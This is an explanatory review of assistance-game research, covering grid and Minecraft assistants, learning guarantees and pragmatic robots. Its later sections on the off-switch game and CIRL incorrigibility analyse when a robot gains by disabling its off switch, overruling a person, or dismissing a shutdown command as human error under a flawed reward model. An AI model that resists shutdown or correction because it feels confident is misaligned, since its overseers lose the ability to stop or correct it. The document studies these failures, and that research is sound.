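Woodward, Finn and Hausman (2019), in *Learning to Interactively Learn and Assist*, trained two neural networks together on a series of assistance games. In the first experiments, the two moved around a 5-by-5 grid with ten objects of two kinds and had to collect only one kind. Only the "principal", which stood in for a human, was given the correct kind, so the "assistant" had to infer it from the principal's actions.

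| Average reward | Principal moves freely | Each move by the principal has a penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Principal alone | 4.0 | 1.2 |
| Principal and assistant | 4.6 | 3.6 |
| Principal and an assistant that knows the target | 4.9 | 4.0 |

When the principal could move without a penalty, it did most of the collecting, and the assistant earned only 1.3 of the 4.6. With a penalty of 0.4 for each of the principal's moves, the assistant earned 3.2 of the 3.6. Because the two shared the penalty, the principal left most of the work to the assistant, without any rule about saving the principal effort.

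The networks couldn't use words, so they had to communicate by moving. Woodward and colleagues report that the assistants sought information and, when it helped, made movements that worked as questions, which the principal answered. Ten people then played with trained assistants and scored significantly higher than they did alone. This is good evidence that asking can emerge from a shared reward, although the game was very simple.

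The theory describes the best policy, but a learning algorithm may never reach it, so training may not find the questions that would be useful. Ramrakhya and colleagues' robot, for example, never succeeded when they rewarded it only for finishing the task.

In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) met a similar problem in a much larger game. Their assistant helps a person build a house in Minecraft, a block-building video game, but can't see the person's plan. Earlier assistance games had fewer than 20 possible goals, while this one has about 10⁴⁰⁰. Both players gain 1 point for each correct change to a block and lose 1 for each wrong change.

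With PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, the assistant learned to build little or nothing because most of its early guesses lost points. AssistanceZero instead trains a network to predict rewards and the person's next actions, then uses these predictions to search through possible futures. This separates prediction from action, which somewhat supports the practical case for modules, but the search still accounts for the remaining uncertainty about the goal.

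| Assistant, with a simulated human | House completed | Human's building actions | Share of house built by the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.8% | 200 | – |
| Best version of PPO | 74.1% | 191 | 7.2% |
| AssistanceZero | 79.8% | 158 | 27.0% |

In a study with real players, the assistant significantly reduced the number of actions they needed to build a house. The players rated it nearly as helpful as an expert human assistant. In one case, the assistant had built the walls too high. When the player removed a single block, the assistant inferred the right height and removed the other extra blocks.

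Players found the Minecraft assistant trained through an assistance game considerably more helpful than one trained by a process like the early stages of language-model training, which learn from examples. Laidlaw and colleagues argue that assistance games could replace RLHF, partly because RLHF discourages clarifying questions. But the other assistant had no RLHF stage, so the study doesn't compare the two methods directly. The Minecraft assistant also couldn't ask anything in words, since it could only move, place or break blocks, or do nothing. The study therefore doesn't test asking, though it does support the claim about learning from ordinary actions.

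### Guarantees, and correcting a robot in one move

Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, studied what a person and an assistant can learn over many rounds. In each round, the person sees their current preference and acts, the assistant sees only that action and responds, and both receive a reward. The researchers measure the pair's shortfall as

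(1 − 1/e) × (total reward of the best fixed pair of policies) − (total reward earned).

The factor 1 − 1/e is about 63%. They give efficient algorithms for which the shortfall over T rounds grows roughly as T^(3/4), so the shortfall per round shrinks towards zero. If the two sides start with a shared code that links the person's actions to policies for the assistant, the shortfall grows only as √T. They prove that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a share above 63% unless two classes of computational problem that most computer scientists believe to be different are the same.

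These are the first guarantees of this kind for repeated assistance games, but they depend on strong assumptions. The person must also follow the algorithm, and the assistant must see the exact reward after every round, whereas a household robot doesn't get an exact measure of how much someone liked their mug.

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, look for games that a robot can solve quickly because one action by the person reveals the goal. Their example also shows a weakness in robots that assume people act as if they were alone. A person and a robot have stacked two blocks and will each add one more. The person wants one of two shapes. The first requires the next block to go at the side, while the second requires one block at the side and one on top, in either order.

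Suppose the robot gives the first shape a probability of 0.2, but that is the one the person wants. They put a block at the side. The robot assumes that someone who wanted the second shape would do the same half the time, so it raises the probability of the first only to

0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5) = 0.33.

The robot then puts a block on top and completes the wrong shape. If the person had put a block on top instead, the robot would have added one at the side, with the same result. Whenever the robot starts below one-third, the person can't get the first shape whatever they do.

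The proposed solution is a "pragmatic" robot that assumes people choose actions partly to inform it. Someone who wanted the second shape would put their block on top, because that fits only that shape. The robot therefore takes a block at the side to mean the first shape, so the person can get either shape.

One objection is that people may not be sending signals. If 80% of people want the second shape and half of those start at the side without intending a signal, the pragmatic robot will build the wrong shape 40% of the time, compared with 20% for the ordinary robot. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac reply that a pragmatic robot gives people more control, even if its model of them is inaccurate, because it responds more to what they do. This is true once people have learned how the robot interprets their moves, but a robot that could ask "Which shape?" would give them the same control on the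 first attempt.

### The off-switch game

In a progress report, the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley (CHAI, 2020) expects that machines uncertain about what people want will be cautious, defer to people and let people switch them off. The main formal argument for this strong safety claim is in *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016).

A robot is considering a plan that is worth U to a person, but it doesn't know U. It can switch itself off, which is worth 0. It can disable its off switch and act, which is worth U. Or it can announce the plan and wait, so that the person either allows it or switches the robot off. If π(U) is the probability that the person allows a plan worth U, the robot's incentive to wait is

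Δ = E[π(U) × U] − max{E[U], 0}.

This is another form of the value of information, because waiting amounts to asking "Shall I?" If the person always allows good plans and stops bad ones, Δ is never negative, and it is positive as long as the robot believes the plan could be either good or bad.

The table assumes that the plan is worth either 10 or −20, and that the person always stops a bad plan.

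| Robot's confidence that the plan is good | Value of acting at once | Value of waiting if the person never errs | Value of waiting if they stop 5% of good plans |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 4 | 8 | 7.6 |
| 95% | 8.5 | 9.5 | 9.0 |
| 99% | 9.7 | 9.9 | 9.4 |
| 100% | 10 | 10 | 9.5 |

If the person judges plans perfectly, the robot never gains by disabling its off switch, but its incentive to leave the switch alone disappears as it becomes certain whether its plan is good. If the person stops 5% of good plans, the robot does better by acting at once when it is more than about 98% sure the plan is good. If waiting carries a penalty of 1, the robot stops waiting at 95%, even when the person judges perfectly.

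In the game, acting without asking and disabling the switch are the same choice. But a household robot can bring the blue mug without asking and still stop when someone tells it to. Confidence is a good reason to skip a question but a much weaker reason to prevent a correction, since leaving the switch alone usually has almost no downside.

Sometimes the robot should overrule the person, though. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone. The car knows it should drive there safely, and giving the toddler an off switch would be irresponsible. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) considers several other kinds of imperfect judgement and finds that the robot leaves its off switch alone only if it is uncertain about what the person wants, though uncertainty doesn't guarantee this.

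Even a perfectly rational person may not be enough if each side knows something the other doesn't. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) describes an assistant with code for deleting files that works on only one version of an operating system, either the old or the new. The assistant knows which version the code is for, and the person knows which one they have.

Suppose code for the right version is worth 6, code for the wrong version is worth −4, and all combinations are equally likely. If the assistant always asks "Shall I run it?", the person doesn't learn which version the code is for, so they do best to say yes every time, which earns 1 on average. If the assistant runs new-version code without asking and asks only about old-version code, the person can infer the version from being asked, and the average rises to 2. So an uncertain assistant with a rational user can do better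 by sometimes not asking. But if the assistant could say "This code is for the old version. Shall I run it?", it should always ask, and the average would be 3, because the question would include what the person needs to know.

### Confidence in the wrong model

A more serious objection is that a robot can become certain for bad reasons. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) presents scenarios in which an error in the reward model, such as a programmer's mistake, removes the robot's incentive to obey a shutdown command.

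The earlier clean carpet example shows how this can happen. Suppose none of the reward functions the robot considers possible includes the state of the carpet. The robot is then certain its route is good. When the person tells it to stop, Bayes' rule keeps the probability of a bad route at zero, so the robot attributes the command to human error. This case is the last row of the table, where acting is worth 10 and letting a fallible person decide is worth 9.5.

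The robot's model of the person can be wrong as well. *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2019) drops the assumption that people already know what they want. In its model, a person requests one of several options, the robot decides which one they get, and only the person sees how good it was. If the robot assumes people know their own tastes, it may provide whatever they request most often. Chan and colleagues prove that this can leave someone who is still learning stuck with a worse option forever. For example, someone whose first cup of a new tea was badly made might never request it again, and the robot would treat this as a settled preference.

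A robot that accounts for the person still learning can offer the tea again. It may help most when the person follows a poor but informative strategy. For example, someone who repeats a choice after a good result and switches after a bad one will keep making mistakes when alone. But if every result is either good or bad, the robot can infer from their next request exactly how the last one turned out, and use this to choose as well as anyone could.

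Defenders of assistance games can reply that a well-designed robot should become certain only after a lot of evidence. By then, it would usually be right, and its refusal to defer would resemble the car's refusal to obey the toddler. This reply works only if the robot's list of possible goals includes the right one. Otherwise, more evidence makes the robot more confident in whichever wrong goal fits the evidence best. A designer could reserve some probability for goals that aren't on the list, as KnowNo does with "an option not listed here", but would have to decide how much.

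*Human Control* (2023) gives conditions under which an assistance-game agent is sure to shut down when it should. The agent must be able to work out the hidden facts behind the person's choice, know everything else the person has observed, and control its own shutdown. The person must also never request an unnecessary shutdown. Few home robots could meet all of these conditions.

Carey suggests relying on weaker assumptions. A robot might obey shutdown commands as long as one small, verified module works, even if its reward model is wrong, but Carey also finds difficulties with simple ways of doing this. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) gives another reason not to leave shutdown to the reward function. It proves that no agent that maximises a single reward can meet all five standard criteria for accepting correction in every POMDP of a certain class, where the available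 actions include shutdown and tampering with the agent's own reward.

Even with a separate stop mechanism, a robot whose model leaves out the carpet wouldn't ask before crossing it, so someone would have to be watching to stop the robot.
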